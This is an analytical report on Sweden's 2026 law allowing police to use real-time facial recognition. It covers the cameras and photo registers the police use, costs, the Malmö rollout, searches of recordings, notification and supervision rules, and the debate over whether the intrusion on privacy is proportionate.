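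The Swedish arrangement may still be lawful. *Prokuratuur* concerned phone records under a different EU law, and those records can reveal far more about one person's life than a single alert at a station. But a facial recognition search affects everyone who passes the camera, and the European Commission believes the court's reasoning may apply. If the court agreed and found that prosecutors were not independent enough, their permits would not satisfy Article 5 and the searches would fall under the EU ban.

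A Swedish court could ask the Court of Justice to settle the question, but it may rarely get the chance. Nobody can appeal a prosecutor's permit, and the police have no duty under the Act to inform the target of a preventive search. The question would most likely come up in a criminal trial, if the defendant learned that the police had used facial recognition to find them.

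## The cameras, photographs and software the police use

Even with a permit, the police need live pictures from the right place, an image of the person they are looking for and software to compare the two. The Act doesn't provide any of these, and other laws determine which cameras the police may use and which photographs they may take from registers. The police have to buy or build the rest.

### The police's own cameras

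The government wants the police to have at least 5,000 cameras by the end of 2027. The Ministry of Justice presented this target in November 2025 and said that extra money in the budget would allow a large increase, but its slides do not include the number of cameras the police already had. In June 2026, Flamman wrote that the police would use thousands of public surveillance cameras already in place.

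The Act took effect across Sweden on one day, but except in emergencies the police may run the software only in the area a permit covers. They must first connect the cameras there to a system that can compare faces, and they were still planning that work in June. Flamman's headline that the cameras were now being connected to AI makes the change sound more sudden than it was.

The number of cameras is also a poor guide to how many places the police can search for faces, because many cameras only give an overview of a street or square. A camera high on a pole can show a fight clearly but film faces at too steep an angle, or with too few pixels, for reliable recognition. One camera at face height by a station entrance may be more useful for finding a fugitive than a dozen above the square outside.

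The police can also move cameras. During the 2024 Eurovision Song Contest in Malmö, they parked a trailer with cameras outside the concert hall Malmö Live, according to the Swedish Police Authority's *Police camera surveillance to increase during Eurovision*. A trailer suits a short search because the police can park it where they expect the person to be.

### Cameras that belong to others

Municipalities, transport companies and shops run many of the cameras that a wanted person is likely to pass. The Act gives the police no new right to images from these cameras. The government argued that the software only analyses images the police already have. For cameras run by others, that is true only if the police already receive the live feed, because a recording delivered the next morning is too late for a real-time search.

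The police therefore need both a legal basis and a technical connection for each outside camera. In June 2025, the Police Authority (Polismyndigheten) told the Justice Ministry that wide use of real-time facial recognition would require it to keep expanding the ways it collects camera footage and to add capacity to store, process and transmit the data.

Since 1 April 2025, municipalities and regions, among others, have no longer needed a permit for camera surveillance. Parliament made the change by passing Bill 2024/25:93, which the government submitted on 23 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sweden* (2025).

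These rules matter for facial recognition because the Act limits the purposes of a search but does not list the places where one can be carried out. If a municipality puts up cameras in a park and lawfully shares the live picture with the police, a prosecutor or court can include the park in a permit. As more cameras are added, the police could therefore use facial recognition in more places without parliament amending the Act.

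The rules on camera surveillance may change again. On 3 July 2026, two days after the Act took effect, the government ordered an inquiry to map and analyse them and propose improvements. Regeringskansliet's *Förbättrade möjligheter för kamerabevakning* (2026), which announced the inquiry, has a title that means "improved opportunities for camera surveillance", which suggests that the government wanted more surveillance. The change that would matter most for the Act would be a general right for the police to connect to other people's live cameras.

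### Where the wanted person's picture comes from

The software misses more people when the photograph is poor or old, so the police should use the best and most recent one they can lawfully obtain. If they have arrested a man before, they may have a sharp photograph of him, taken from the front in even light. For a missing woman, they may have to get one from her family or her social media accounts. For an unknown gunman, the only picture may be a blurred still from a camera outside a restaurant.

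An officer who knows a suspect's name can look up his photograph in a police register. If the police have only a picture of his face, they can compare it with all the faces in a register to find out who he is.

Under Sweden's Criminal Data Act, the police may process biometric data only if a law specifically provides for it and it is absolutely necessary. The act also forbids searches meant to select a group of people based on sensitive data. The government explains in its memorandum on retrospective identification that this ban can cover biometric searches in registers, so the police need an exemption for each register they search. They have exemptions for the registers they use today. The government saw no need to add another in the 2026 law because it does not regard real-time facial recognition as a register search.

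That reasoning fits the requirement to search for a particular person, but it would not fit a system that compared passers-by with everyone in the police's photograph register.

If the camera outside the restaurant has filmed the gunman's face, an investigator can ask the National Forensic Centre (Nationellt forensiskt centrum), the police's forensic laboratory, to compare the image with its registers. The software lists people who look similar, and the investigators check whether other evidence points to one of them. If it does, they may get a name and a much better photograph to use in a live search. If there is no match, they can still search for him with the original image.

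Since July 2025, new rules meant for investigations of serious crime have given the police more biometric data. According to Biometric Update's *Swedish police want to fight crime with live facial recognition*, the proposal behind the rules included wider collection of biometric data, new biometric registers, and matching against the fingerprints and facial photographs held by the Migration Agency, which handles asylum and residence permits.

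A migration photograph can therefore help the police identify an unknown person. It is less clear whether they may then copy that photograph onto the watchlist for a live search, which is a different use of the data. The rules on passport photographs are also unclear. Parliament could have settled both questions by listing the permitted sources in the Act.

Which photographs the police can search affects who is easiest to identify. If they can search the Migration Agency's photographs but not those of passport holders, they will identify unknown suspects more often when the suspects are immigrants than when they were born in Sweden and have never been arrested. This would happen even if the software were equally accurate for both groups.

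The government has proposed letting the police compare biometric data with the Tax Agency's in cases of certain serious crimes, according to the property magazine Fastighetstidningen. The Tax Agency keeps Sweden's population register, and the main aim of the proposal is to stop people from registering under several identities. The police would gain access to data that the state collects for reasons unrelated to suspicion of a crime.

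### Staff, cost and supplier

The Justice Ministry thought that the software would replace some manual review of images and so reduce the police's workload and costs. Polismyndigheten disagreed. It said that a live alert is useful only if someone can act on it immediately, so the police would need staff on duty throughout a search. It also said that a person would have to confirm the identification from the images before officers could act.

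Its objection is convincing and weakens one of the government's main arguments for the law. Without the software, nobody would watch every face in a station to find one man, so a live search replaces little manual work.

Polismyndigheten estimated that wide use would cost 50–100 million kronor a year. This was more than its current funding allowed, and its budget request for 2026–2028 covered only part of it. Each search would cost 500,000–1 million kronor if the police carried out 100 a year, or 50,000–100,000 kronor if they carried out 1,000. These figures overstate the cost of facial recognition alone, because some of the money would pay for cameras, storage and networks that the police could also use for other work.

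By June the police had not said who would supply the system, or whether they would extend the image analysis software they already use on recordings. Flamman noted that the police had bought AI services from Palantir, an American data analysis company. That is not evidence that Palantir will supply the real-time system.

Elias Rudberg, a board member of the Swedish digital rights association DFRI, told Flamman that a private company would very probably deliver the technology, and that neither the government nor the police would know for sure what it did with the information. The government answered that the police are responsible for ensuring that any system from a private partner meets all the requirements. The police will find this legal responsibility hard to fulfil unless their contract lets them inspect the system's logs and control where it stores the templates.

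Rudberg also objected to calling the tool limited, because the cameras would always register everyone's face. This is true during an active search, but the law bars the police from running the software at other times.

### The start in Malmö

In August 2026, the police in southern Sweden told Swedish Radio's local station P4 Malmöhus that they would start using real-time facial recognition that autumn. Gräsberg, who reported the station's story, writes that Malmö would have the system. Jimmy Lindin, head of the region's camera surveillance and analysis section, hoped it would help the police arrest more people who carry out contract killings. Lindin said the police would be much faster in those cases, and "if you are the perpetrator, you will probably be caught".

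Contract killing cases are a good first use of real-time facial recognition, especially in Malmö, where trains reach Denmark in well under an hour. The city's police also have experience with cameras. Lindin already led the region's camera section during Eurovision, when the Swedish Police Authority used cameras to follow events live and respond quickly.

Lindin's prediction is too confident. The police must have a usable picture of the killer before he leaves the area, and he must then show his face to a connected camera. If he wore a mask during the shooting and no witness can identify him, the police have no picture to put on the watchlist. A killer who drives away may not pass a suitable camera. The system could still be worth having if it caught a few killers who would otherwise have escaped, but nobody yet knows how often that will happen.

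It isn't clear whether the system launched as planned. Swedish news coverage since August does not appear to include any report of the police using it, and the August story doesn't name a supplier or give test results or the number of cameras. There also seems to be no public count of permits or arrests.

The police may have made searches that have not been reported in the news. Under the secrecy rules in the November 2025 draft, which Regeringen reproduces in its memorandum, information about a search is secret for up to 40 years if releasing it could defeat the purpose of the search or harm future police work. The police have good reason not to reveal which station they are watching or whom they are looking for, but that reason does not apply to the total number of searches, the number of false alerts or the results of accuracy tests, as long as they are published without details that identify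 a case.

### Searching recordings afterwards

Swedish police were already using retrospective facial recognition while the live system was being prepared. The Swedish government reports that they had used it in about a hundred cases by late 2025, mainly serious crimes, and that it had been important in several murder investigations. The police mostly searched for suspects, but sometimes for victims.

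The police used face recognition to find the suspect in a murder during the 2022 Almedalen political festival on the island of Gotland. They could not follow him through the recordings by searching for his clothing, because he changed clothes several times. The government describes face recognition as decisive for the investigation.

In 2025 the police analysed about four years of film every month. That is around 35,000 hours, which would take more than 200 people working full time to watch at normal speed. The police say the technology has saved them thousands of hours in total, far less than the length of the film. This is probably because officers would never have watched most of it, so the software has let them search more material as well as search it faster.

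This record is better evidence of usefulness than any Sweden has for live searches. It also supports the Centre Party's suggestion that the police should use AI on recordings instead, at least in investigations where a delay of a few hours does no harm.

The government's companion proposal, Ds 2025:32, would regulate some of this work. It would let the police, the Security Service and Swedish Customs search recordings for a suspect or convicted person if a prosecutor grants a permit. The police would need a permit to trace the movements of an already identified suspect before and after the crime, but not to identify a possible suspect for the first time.

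| | Live search under the Act | Search of recordings under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Police, and the Security Service in limited cases | Police, Customs, and the Security Service in limited cases |
| Crimes, for suspects | In Annex II, with a maximum of at least four years | Any crime, if the search is necessary and proportionate |
| Who decides, for suspects | Court | Prosecutor |
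| The permit specifies | Person, purpose, period and area | Person, crime and recordings |
| Urgent cases | Apply within 24 hours | Apply within 48 hours |

If the prosecutor refused a permit after a search had begun, the police would have to stop and delete the results, but they could keep the recordings and the database of faces. The ministry proposed no right of appeal and no duty to tell the person about the search, because it considers the technology a more efficient way to go through material the police already have.

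That argument is weaker for the searches that would need a permit. A live alert shows that a man is at the station now, while a search through three weeks of recordings from many cameras can show where he sleeps, whom he meets and which clinic he visits. The prosecutor would have to consider the places and period that the recordings cover, but the proposal sets no maximum for either.

Swedish Customs (Tullverket) sometimes discovers smuggled goods only after they have entered the country. Its officers then have to trace the goods back through hours of border footage by hand, and they often fail to identify the smuggler. Tullverket (2026) welcomed the proposal in March. The proposal would not let Customs search registers to identify an unknown face, because Customs has no exemption from the ban on such searches.

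The Swedish police roughly estimated 50 to 100 permit cases a week, or 2,600 to 5,200 a year. Customs expected 100 to 250 applications in the first year and up to about 1,000 a year within three years. Finnish police expect around ten permits a year under a similar proposal. Sweden has only about twice as many people as Finland, so population cannot explain the difference. Either Swedish police plan to use the technology much more, or the two countries differ on which searches need a permit.

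Prosecutors would have to examine thousands of applications without extra funding, because the government thought their existing budget would cover the cost. With so many to examine, they might approve routine requests without much thought.

### The proposal's uncertain timetable

The Ministry of Justice (Justitiedepartementet) sent the proposal out for comment on 19 December 2025 with *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (2025). The recipients included courts, civil rights groups and the journalists' union. The Chancellor of Justice replied in March 2026 with *Promemorian Polisens och Tullverket användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2026), which drew attention to the privacy risks and the lack of a right of appeal.

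The data protection authority, IMY, agreed with the ministry that the new law could allow the police to process biometric data when searching for convicted people. But in its *Yttrande över Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering*, IMY was unsure about part of the legal basis the ministry had proposed.

The law was meant to take effect on 1 January 2027, but no bill seems to have followed the consultation. When the ministry chose that date, the EU's permit rule for recordings was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rule to 2 December 2027, so the delay to the Swedish law matters less. Until the rule applies, the police can continue to search recordings under data protection law without a permit. The ministry expected that they could keep using their existing software this way until August 2030, unless they changed it significantly.

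### Government after the September election

The coalition that wrote the Act was still planning more police powers six days before the election. On 7 September 2026, Strömmer held a press conference on new police tools with Henrik Vinge of the Sweden Democrats, as announced in Regeringskansliet's *Pressträff om nya verktyg till polisen för en stärkt brottsbekämpning* (2026).

In Sweden, ministers who have resigned stay on as a caretaker government until a new one takes office. A caretaker government by convention avoids controversial new bills. The parties had not agreed on a successor to Kristersson by early November, so the same coalition was still in office when the police were due to start in Malmö.

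No new government had formed, so there was no new policy on facial recognition. The police can start using the technology without a new policy because the Act remains in force whoever governs. The next government will have to decide whether to fund wide use, whether to go ahead with the law on recordings and what to do with the camera inquiry. These decisions could affect how widely facial recognition is used in Sweden more than amending the Act would.

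## Notification, supervision and review after use

The government that decides how widely the police use live facial recognition will need to know how the first searches went. The permits will contain little of this information, because a prosecutor or court normally grants them before anyone knows the results. The Act and its ordinances therefore add checks before the police first use a system and after every search.

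### Before the first search

Under section 3 of the Act, before the Police Authority and the Security Service use a system for the first time, they must assess how it affects fundamental rights. Article 27 of the AI Act lists what the assessment must contain. The police must describe how and how often they plan to use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the result to IMY.

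The Criminal Data Act requires a separate assessment of the risks to personal data, and the government's November 2025 draft treats this assessment as a normal step before the police start using facial recognition. If there is a particular risk to privacy, the police must consult IMY in good time before they begin. This consultation may be the more useful check, because IMY can object before the police have scanned anyone.

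Sweden's national human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) opposed the whole law. Its *Remissvar Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) called it remarkable that the prosecutor or court would not have to check that the police had assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. The government answered that the assessment does not concern any particular search. That explains why a judge need not study the assessment each time, but not why the police shouldn't have to confirm that it exists. Prosecutors and courts can still ask for confirmation, and they have good reason to, since EU law does not allow a search without an assessment.

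Civil Rights Defenders wanted the public to be able to read the assessments. The government replied that anyone can request a copy and that the authorities will decide whether to release it under the ordinary secrecy rules. Because the assessments are not about individual searches, the police should be able to publish most of their content without waiting for a request.

The Left and the Greens thought a single assessment was not enough. In a joint reservation, they asked for recurring risk analyses, continuous testing and outside review of the system's accuracy. The majority of Justitieutskottet, the parliamentary justice committee, pointed to data protection law and to the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where suppliers can develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance. However, the sandboxes do not oblige the police to test the product they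 have bought on the cameras they use.

The human rights institute cited advice from the UN's committee on racial discrimination that police should pilot such technology under independent monitoring and let researchers examine the code. The start in Malmö could serve as such a pilot, although the Act does not require one.

Parliament also passed a companion law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), which will require the police to register the system in the EU database. The law takes effect on a date the government chooses, and the government did not appear to have chosen one by early December 2026. It had left the date open because the EU was discussing a delay to parts of the AI Act. The government thought EU lawmakers cannot have meant to block the exception for live facial recognition just because the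 database was not yet open.

The police need to register each system only once, so the exception for urgent searches should matter only while a system is new. The public cannot see the police's entries, so it will gain little from registration.

### What the police must report

Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), the government ordinance that supplements the Act, requires the agency that started the search to report every use to IMY. One report is enough because IMY is also the market surveillance authority for this technology. It received that role on 1 July 2026 through Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:975) med instruktion för Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* (2026).

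The ordinance itself requires only that the police state in the report if they started using facial recognition without a permit. For the other contents, it refers to Article 5 of the AI Act, which does not specify them fully. The police could therefore meet the requirement by reporting that they searched for someone with a court's permit, without saying how the search went. The ordinance also sets no deadline for the report.

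The government issued the ordinance under its own powers, so it could close these gaps by requiring the missing figures in the next one, without a vote in parliament.

### Who receives a notice, and when

If the police find the Malmö gunman at the railway station and arrest him, section 17 entitles him to a notice, because they located him as part of a criminal investigation. The prosecutor who applied for the permit, or who notified the court of a search that had already ended, must send the notice as soon as doing so would not harm the purpose of the search. The notice must state the purpose, the period and the area or areas. The ordinance does not require it to give the reasons for the permit or to mention that the police began without one.

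The prosecutor must postpone the notice for as long as certain secrecy rules apply. These rules protect foreign relations, defence, criminal investigations, police intelligence work and individuals' personal circumstances. No notice is required if the person already has the information, has died or remains unidentified, or if the notice would obviously be pointless.

Section 18 requires a final decision on notification if secrecy or the risk of harm has prevented a notice for 18 months after the search ended. If either obstacle remains at that point, the person will never be notified. The government wanted an outer limit so that the decision would not come very late or not at all. But an investigation into a criminal network can easily last longer than 18 months, so the limit may end the duty to notify in some of the cases where the police have kept a search secret longest. Neither the Act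 nor the ordinance requires the prosecutor to tell IMY how many people are never notified for this reason.

Someone who receives a notice cannot appeal the permit. Under the Criminal Data Act, they can ask the police to correct or delete their data or restrict its use, appeal if the police refuse, and claim damages for unlawful processing.

The Swedish Prosecution Authority opposed the duty to notify because it thought the work would take too many resources for a method that intrudes less than secret surveillance. The government agreed that the method is less intrusive but kept the duty for investigations and prosecutions, partly because prosecutors may prepare an application more carefully if they know the person will hear of it.

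### Who is never told

The ministry memorandum proposed notifying more people, including those the police looked for but did not find and those they sought in order to enforce a sentence. The government removed both groups.

| Person | Notice | The government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Found in an investigation or prosecution | Yes, with exceptions | They can judge the intrusion and react to it |
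| Sought in an investigation but not found | No | Hard to reach, and the intrusion is smaller |
| Found through crime prevention | No | A notice could defeat the purpose of intelligence work |
| Found so that they can serve a sentence | No | Their need for protection does not justify it |
| Passer-by | No | The police would have to identify everyone they scanned |

The most serious gap is in prevention, where no court reviews the search and the police may follow a lead that turns out to be wrong. Justitiekanslern, the Chancellor of Justice, thought the government should consider a duty to notify people in these cases too, because the technology intrudes so deeply on privacy. The Left and the Greens asked for notification to be the main rule. Westerlund argued that a state governed by law should not expand surveillance without clear rules on information and later review.

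The government answered that intelligence work is forward-looking and general, that a notice could undermine it, and that the rule would need many exceptions and produce many late notices. These are good reasons to delay notice in many cases but weak reasons never to give it. For example, if the police stop watching a man because a tip was false, they may have nothing left to protect a year later. Sections 17 and 18 already contain the secrecy exceptions and a final date, and parliament could have applied them to preventive searches.

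Notifying passers-by individually would require the police to identify them, which would intrude on their privacy far more than the original scan. Civil Rights Defenders suggested signs at the location or a digital service instead, but the government considered general information, for example on the police website, to be enough.

Once a search no longer needs to be secret, the police could publish its date, hours and place. People could then check whether they had been there, without anyone having to identify them. The objection to signs during a search is strong, because a sign could warn the person the police are looking for, but it does not apply to notice given afterwards.

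The wording of section 17 also seems to leave out people whom the software mistakes for the target, because the police have not identified or located them. Someone whom officers stop by mistake may not know that an alert was the reason. The Criminal Data Act requires the police to inform people who need the information to protect their rights, but with wide exceptions for police work. A clear duty to explain a false alert to the person it affected, as soon as the search is over, would have given them a better chance to complain.

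### What the supervisors can do

IMY has the strongest powers. Under the Criminal Data Act, it can demand documents and access to the personal data the police process, and inspect their premises and equipment. It can warn the police, order them to correct a fault, fine them and, in serious cases, prohibit the processing. IMY supervises how the police handle data and does not review whether a judge should have granted a permit. It could find out, for instance, whether the system deletes the templates of passers-by or whether an officer ran a search outside the permitted area.

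The Commission on Security and Integrity Protection can also inspect the police, state its opinion and recommend changes, but it cannot give them orders or fine them. Its best-known task is to supervise secret coercive measures, but the government does not count live facial recognition as one. Its authority over these searches therefore seems to come from its other task of supervising how the police process personal data.

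Anyone can ask the Commission to check whether the police have processed their data unlawfully, even if they have never received a notice. IMY's reports do not offer this. The Commission will confirm that it has checked, but the person might not learn whether the police ever searched for them. This may be the only practical way for someone the police located through preventive work to have the matter examined, but it helps only people who already suspect something.

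The Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) and the Chancellor of Justice can review individual decisions and criticise the police. According to the government, they could review whether an officer of the right rank started an emergency search. In JO's *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), ombudsman Per Lennerbrant thought the safeguards seemed acceptable for the people named in permits, but that judgement does not cover the people around them.

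In the Centre Party's reservation, Liljeberg argued that the law severely limits the supervisors' insight. This is too harsh in one respect, because IMY will learn of every search the police report and can demand the details. But IMY has to choose which searches to examine, and the basic report gives it little information for making that choice. GRC Report's *From AI to Policing, Sweden’s Data Protection Authority Maps Where Privacy Risks* lists intrusive investigative methods and the collection of biometric data among IMY's priorities for 2026.

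### The Clearview AI case

In February 2021, IMY fined the Police Authority 2.5 million kronor for unlawful facial recognition. Some police employees had used Clearview AI without the authority's authorisation. The American company's service lets customers compare a face with a vast collection of photographs copied from the internet.

IMY found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully, had not assessed the consequences for data protection and had not done enough to ensure that their staff followed the law. It ordered them to train their employees and to inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview, as far as secrecy allowed. The police also had to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview deleted the data.

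The case shows that IMY is willing to act against the police and can order more than a fine. The fine was small for a national police force, at 2.5% to 5% of what the police expect wide use of live facial recognition to cost in a year. The order to have the data deleted mattered more to the people concerned, but the police could not guarantee deletion because a foreign company already had the pictures. Westerlund raised the same worry about the new system, asking how the state would keep search data, logs and matches away from the supplier.

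IMY opened its investigation after news reports about the searches, not after a notification from the police. The duty to report every use is an improvement, but an officer who uses a tool without permission is unlikely to report it. To discover such use, IMY would have to compare the police's reports with the system's logs, and even that would not reveal searches in a product that the police do not officially have.

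Journalists may also find it harder to expose misuse of the new system. Swedish public employees have a constitutional right to give information to the media, in many cases even secret information. Under the November draft, the duty of confidentiality overrides that right for information about live facial recognition. Details about individuals are secret for up to 70 years unless releasing them would clearly do no harm, though a more open test applies in the courts. The Swedish Union of Journalists objected that authorities tend to treat such a rule as absolute secrecy. The government argued that these cases need the same protection as other police work.

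### A review after three years or a law that expires

The government plans to have an inquiry or an agency review the Act, starting around July 2029, about three years after it took effect. The review should examine how the police use the technology in practice and how it affects privacy. The government chose to wait so that there would be enough material for firm conclusions, which is reasonable because the police may make few searches in the first year.

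The Left and the Greens wanted the law to expire after a set period, such as five years, unless parliament decided to keep it. The human rights institute had also called for a time limit, pointing out that a 2024 government inquiry had found a lack of research evidence on how camera surveillance affects crime fighting.

| | The government's plan | The Left and Green proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Starts around mid-2029 | Before parliament decides whether to keep the law |
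| Legal force | A stated intention, not a rule in the Act | A rule in the Act |
| If nobody acts | The law continues | The law expires around mid-2031 |

A review that began in 2029 could have finished well before a time-limited law expired in 2031, so the government's wish to gather enough material was not a reason to reject a time limit. A stronger objection is that the police might hesitate to spend tens of millions of kronor a year on a system they could lose. But they could keep using much of the equipment for other work, and an effective system would have a good chance of renewal.

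An expiry date would mainly have required the police and the government to show that the searches had been worthwhile. Under the Act as passed, critics must instead persuade a government to change a law already in force. An expiry date would also have bound later governments, whereas the planned review depends on the goodwill of ministers who did not promise it.

### What a useful review would need

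In their reservation, the Left and the Greens said an evaluation should establish how often the police had used the technology, in which situations and with what results, and how often it had produced false matches. It should also examine how the authorities had judged proportionality, whether some groups had suffered more than others, and how well notification and supervision had worked. The government said more generally that the police should follow up their use regularly and evaluate whether it had made their work more efficient and improved legal certainty.

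Most of the figures behind such an evaluation fall outside the reports that the police must send to IMY:

| What to record | What it would help to answer | Required in the reports to IMY |
|---|---|---|
| Permits granted and refused | Do prosecutors and courts ever say no? | Yes |
| Searches started without a permit | Has the emergency rule become routine? | Yes |
| Purpose, length and area of each search | Do the police keep searches small? | Not expressly |
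| Faces scanned, alerts and false alerts | How accurate is the system in use? | Not expressly |
| Whether and how the police found the person | Did the technology make a difference? | Not expressly |
| Notices sent, postponed and dropped | Do people learn what happened? | No |

The police would have to count the people scanned from the first search, because they cannot reconstruct the number once the system has deleted the templates. They can keep a running total without storing anything about the people counted. They should also record the match threshold and the software version, because an update could change the error rate during the period.

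It will be harder to find out whether false alerts affect some groups more often. Sweden keeps no official statistics on ethnicity, and registering the origin of everyone who passes a camera would not be worthwhile. The police could instead have an independent laboratory test the software with volunteers, as the British forces did, using Swedish cameras. They could also examine each false alert separately.

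Reviewers will need more than arrest counts to measure the system's benefit. If the police introduce it city by city, reviewers could compare how long it takes to find similar suspects in cities with and without it. Malmö's early start makes this comparison possible, but only if the police also record search times in cities that don't have the system yet.

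## Whether the intrusion is justified

Parliament had to decide whether the intrusion was justified before there were any results from Sweden. The government thought the law struck a reasonable balance. The Centre Party, the national human rights institute and Civil Rights Defenders opposed allowing live facial recognition at all.

### The constitutional and European tests

Sweden's Instrument of Government (regeringsformen), the central part of its constitution, protects everyone against significant intrusions by the state into their privacy. Under chapter 2, section 6, this protection applies if the intrusion happens without consent and involves surveillance or systematic monitoring of someone's personal circumstances. Parliament can limit the right by law, but only under the conditions in section 21. The purpose must be acceptable in a democratic society, and the law may not go further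 than that purpose requires or so far that it threatens the free formation of opinion.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in a similar way. According to Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, the human rights institute, an intrusion must have a basis in law and an acceptable aim, such as preventing crime. It must go no further than the aim requires, and its benefit must be in proportion to the harm. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may use it.

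Fighting serious crime is an acceptable aim, so the disagreement is about whether the law is necessary, proportionate and clear. Parliament's view is not final, because Swedish courts must refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution.

The government accepted that live facial recognition in public places restricts the rights of a potentially large number of people, and argued that the restriction was justified. It did not rely on the doubt over whether a passer-by suffers a "significant" intrusion if the system discards her template within a second.

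### The government's argument

According to Justitieutskottet, the government argues that the state has a duty to protect people. It says organised crime threatens individuals and society as a whole, so the police need effective tools, and a greater intrusion into privacy can be justified than in calmer times. It argues that live facial recognition lets the police act faster, and that the software only processes existing images from cameras that are already there. It adds that the law already lets important public interests override a person's wish not to be seen, and that the Act's conditions, permits, notices and supervision limit the remaining harm.

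The first step shows that Sweden has a serious problem, but not how much this tool would help. In its reply to the ministry memorandum, Lund University's law faculty said the ministry had greatly exaggerated the technology's importance, for example by suggesting that it could reverse the crime trend, and had offered no evidence. That criticism still applies to the bill, because the government gave no estimate of the crimes it expected to prevent. The government had good reason to think live alerts would catch some fugitives, but that would be a much smaller effect than reversing the crime trend.

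The institute also questioned whether a crisis weakens the case for privacy. It cited the preparatory work for the 1976 constitutional reform, according to which protecting rights matters even more when society is under pressure. Both positions can be right, because a rise in murders makes a search for a murderer more urgent without making a search for a less dangerous offender more necessary.

The government also expected the technology to make people feel safer. Civil Rights Defenders' *Yttrande över betänkandet Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) cites interviews from a disadvantaged area where cameras rarely made people feel safer. Residents said that more police on the streets and better cleaning had done more. The interviews were about ordinary cameras, and facial recognition could reassure people if it led to the arrest of someone they feared. Still,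 the interviews are a reason not to count a greater feeling of safety as a benefit before anyone has measured it.

The government also argued that whoever puts up a camera has already weighed the need for it against people's interest in not being watched. The camera surveillance law requires them to consider whether they will use technology that increases the intrusion, such as live facial recognition. This argument may work for new cameras, but someone who put up a camera outside a station in 2019 had no reason to consider a power that the police received in 2026. Even a municipality that installs one today may not know whether the police will ever connect to it. The prosecutor or court therefore has to weigh the intrusion afresh for each search and should not assume that the camera's owner has done so.

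### Whether the software collects anything new

Much depends on the government's claim, which Justitieutskottet accepted, that the technology collects no new information.

If a camera at Malmö's railway station films 50,000 people in a day, the police have footage of people they mostly cannot name. After a match, they know that a certain man was on the platform at 14:12, and they may be able to follow him from there. Civil Rights Defenders argued that the system produces more than a yes or no, because the police also learn where a person is and when. That information was already in the footage, but no officer could have found it in time. People in a crowd have always had some privacy because picking them out takes so much work, and the software removes most of that work.

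The templates of passers-by are also new information, as Lund University's law faculty emphasised. Ordinary footage shows that a woman in a red coat crossed a square. With a template of her face, a computer could find her the next day in another city, even if she wore a different coat. The danger is small if the system deletes the template immediately, but the Act does not expressly require that.

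The government's argument would also justify more than the government wants. If processing existing images added no intrusion, the police could compare everyone at the station with every passport photograph in Sweden, which the AI Act forbids. The EU ban and the Act's own permit rules make sense only if the comparison is itself an intrusion.

Part of the claim still holds, because a single search does not require a new camera. However, the police expect wide use to require more footage.

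Civil Rights Defenders went further and argued that live facial recognition is legally a secret coercive measure, like wiretapping, because an authority uses it without the person's knowledge and presumably against their will, but not as a punishment. This definition is too wide, since it would also cover plain-clothes officers who follow a suspect down a street, which Swedish law does not treat as a coercive measure. Lund's position is easier to defend. It said that, whatever the method is called, the law should treat it as a restriction of fundamental rights in the same way as the rules on coercive measures do.

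### The Council on Legislation's criticism

Liljeberg summarises the Council's opinion on the November 2025 draft in the Centre Party's motion to reject the bill. As an opponent, Liljeberg had no reason to include anything the Council approved of, so the motion is a guide only to the Council's criticism.

According to the motion, the Council found that the law went considerably further than necessary to combat serious violent crime, especially shootings and bombings among criminals. It also noted that the wording would not limit the technology to the most serious crimes and allowed much wider use than the government had described.

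This criticism is relevant to section 21 of the constitution, under which a law is judged against its purpose. The government opens its November 2025 draft by describing shootings and bombings in criminal circles as the problem that the police need new tools to solve. But Annex II also lists environmental crime. If the other conditions were met, the police could scan a railway station for a company director who has no connection to gangs but is suspected of an aggravated environmental crime.

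The government might answer that the law has several purposes. Finding a trafficking victim is worthwhile even if it does nothing to stop shootings, and the bill, as the committee describes it, refers more broadly to serious and organised crime. These purposes can support a broader law, but the government must then show a need for each part of it. Its public case was almost entirely about gang violence, fugitives and kidnapped children.

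After the review, the government changed the wording on victims and future crimes and the rules for short emergency searches, but it left most of the law's scope unchanged. It kept the listed crimes, the four-year maximum sentence, the level of suspicion and the searches to enforce a sentence.

The judges' main objection therefore still applies to suspects and convicted people. The government could have addressed most of it by limiting those searches to listed crimes that involve violence, weapons, kidnapping or trafficking. That limit would barely have restricted the police in the gang cases that ministers used to justify the law.

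Justitieutskottet replied that the bill stayed within the limits of the AI Act and that each search must be absolutely necessary and proportionate. Neither answer fully meets the criticism. The AI Act sets an outer limit for all member states, and as Lund University's law faculty pointed out, Sweden did not have to allow everything the Act permits. The requirement that each search be necessary and proportionate protects people only if prosecutors and judges apply it strictly. Civil Rights Defenders had argued in its objection to the memorandum that a law is not proportionate merely because the authorities are expected to apply it proportionately.

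That objection can go too far, because no law can settle every case in advance, and many Swedish laws leave the final weighing to a court. Parliament can still decide which crimes are never serious enough to justify the intrusion, but it largely left that decision to the EU's list.

### The Centre Party's case for rejection

Liljeberg concluded that the bill failed a basic proportionality test and conflicted with the constitution. This is the party's own conclusion, though it builds on the Council's criticism. In the motion, Liljeberg also argued that the bill was likely to conflict with EU law, which allows exceptions to the ban only very sparingly. Liljeberg objected that the bill would give prosecutors and courts decisions that the constitution assigns to parliament, and that people would have no real chance to appeal.

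The Centre Party compared live facial recognition to another measure it opposed, the EU proposal critics call "chat control", which would have private messages scanned for images of child abuse. It argued that in both cases the state would examine everyone to find a few people. In its motion, the party said history and research show that the power to watch every citizen guarantees abuse instead of effective policing.

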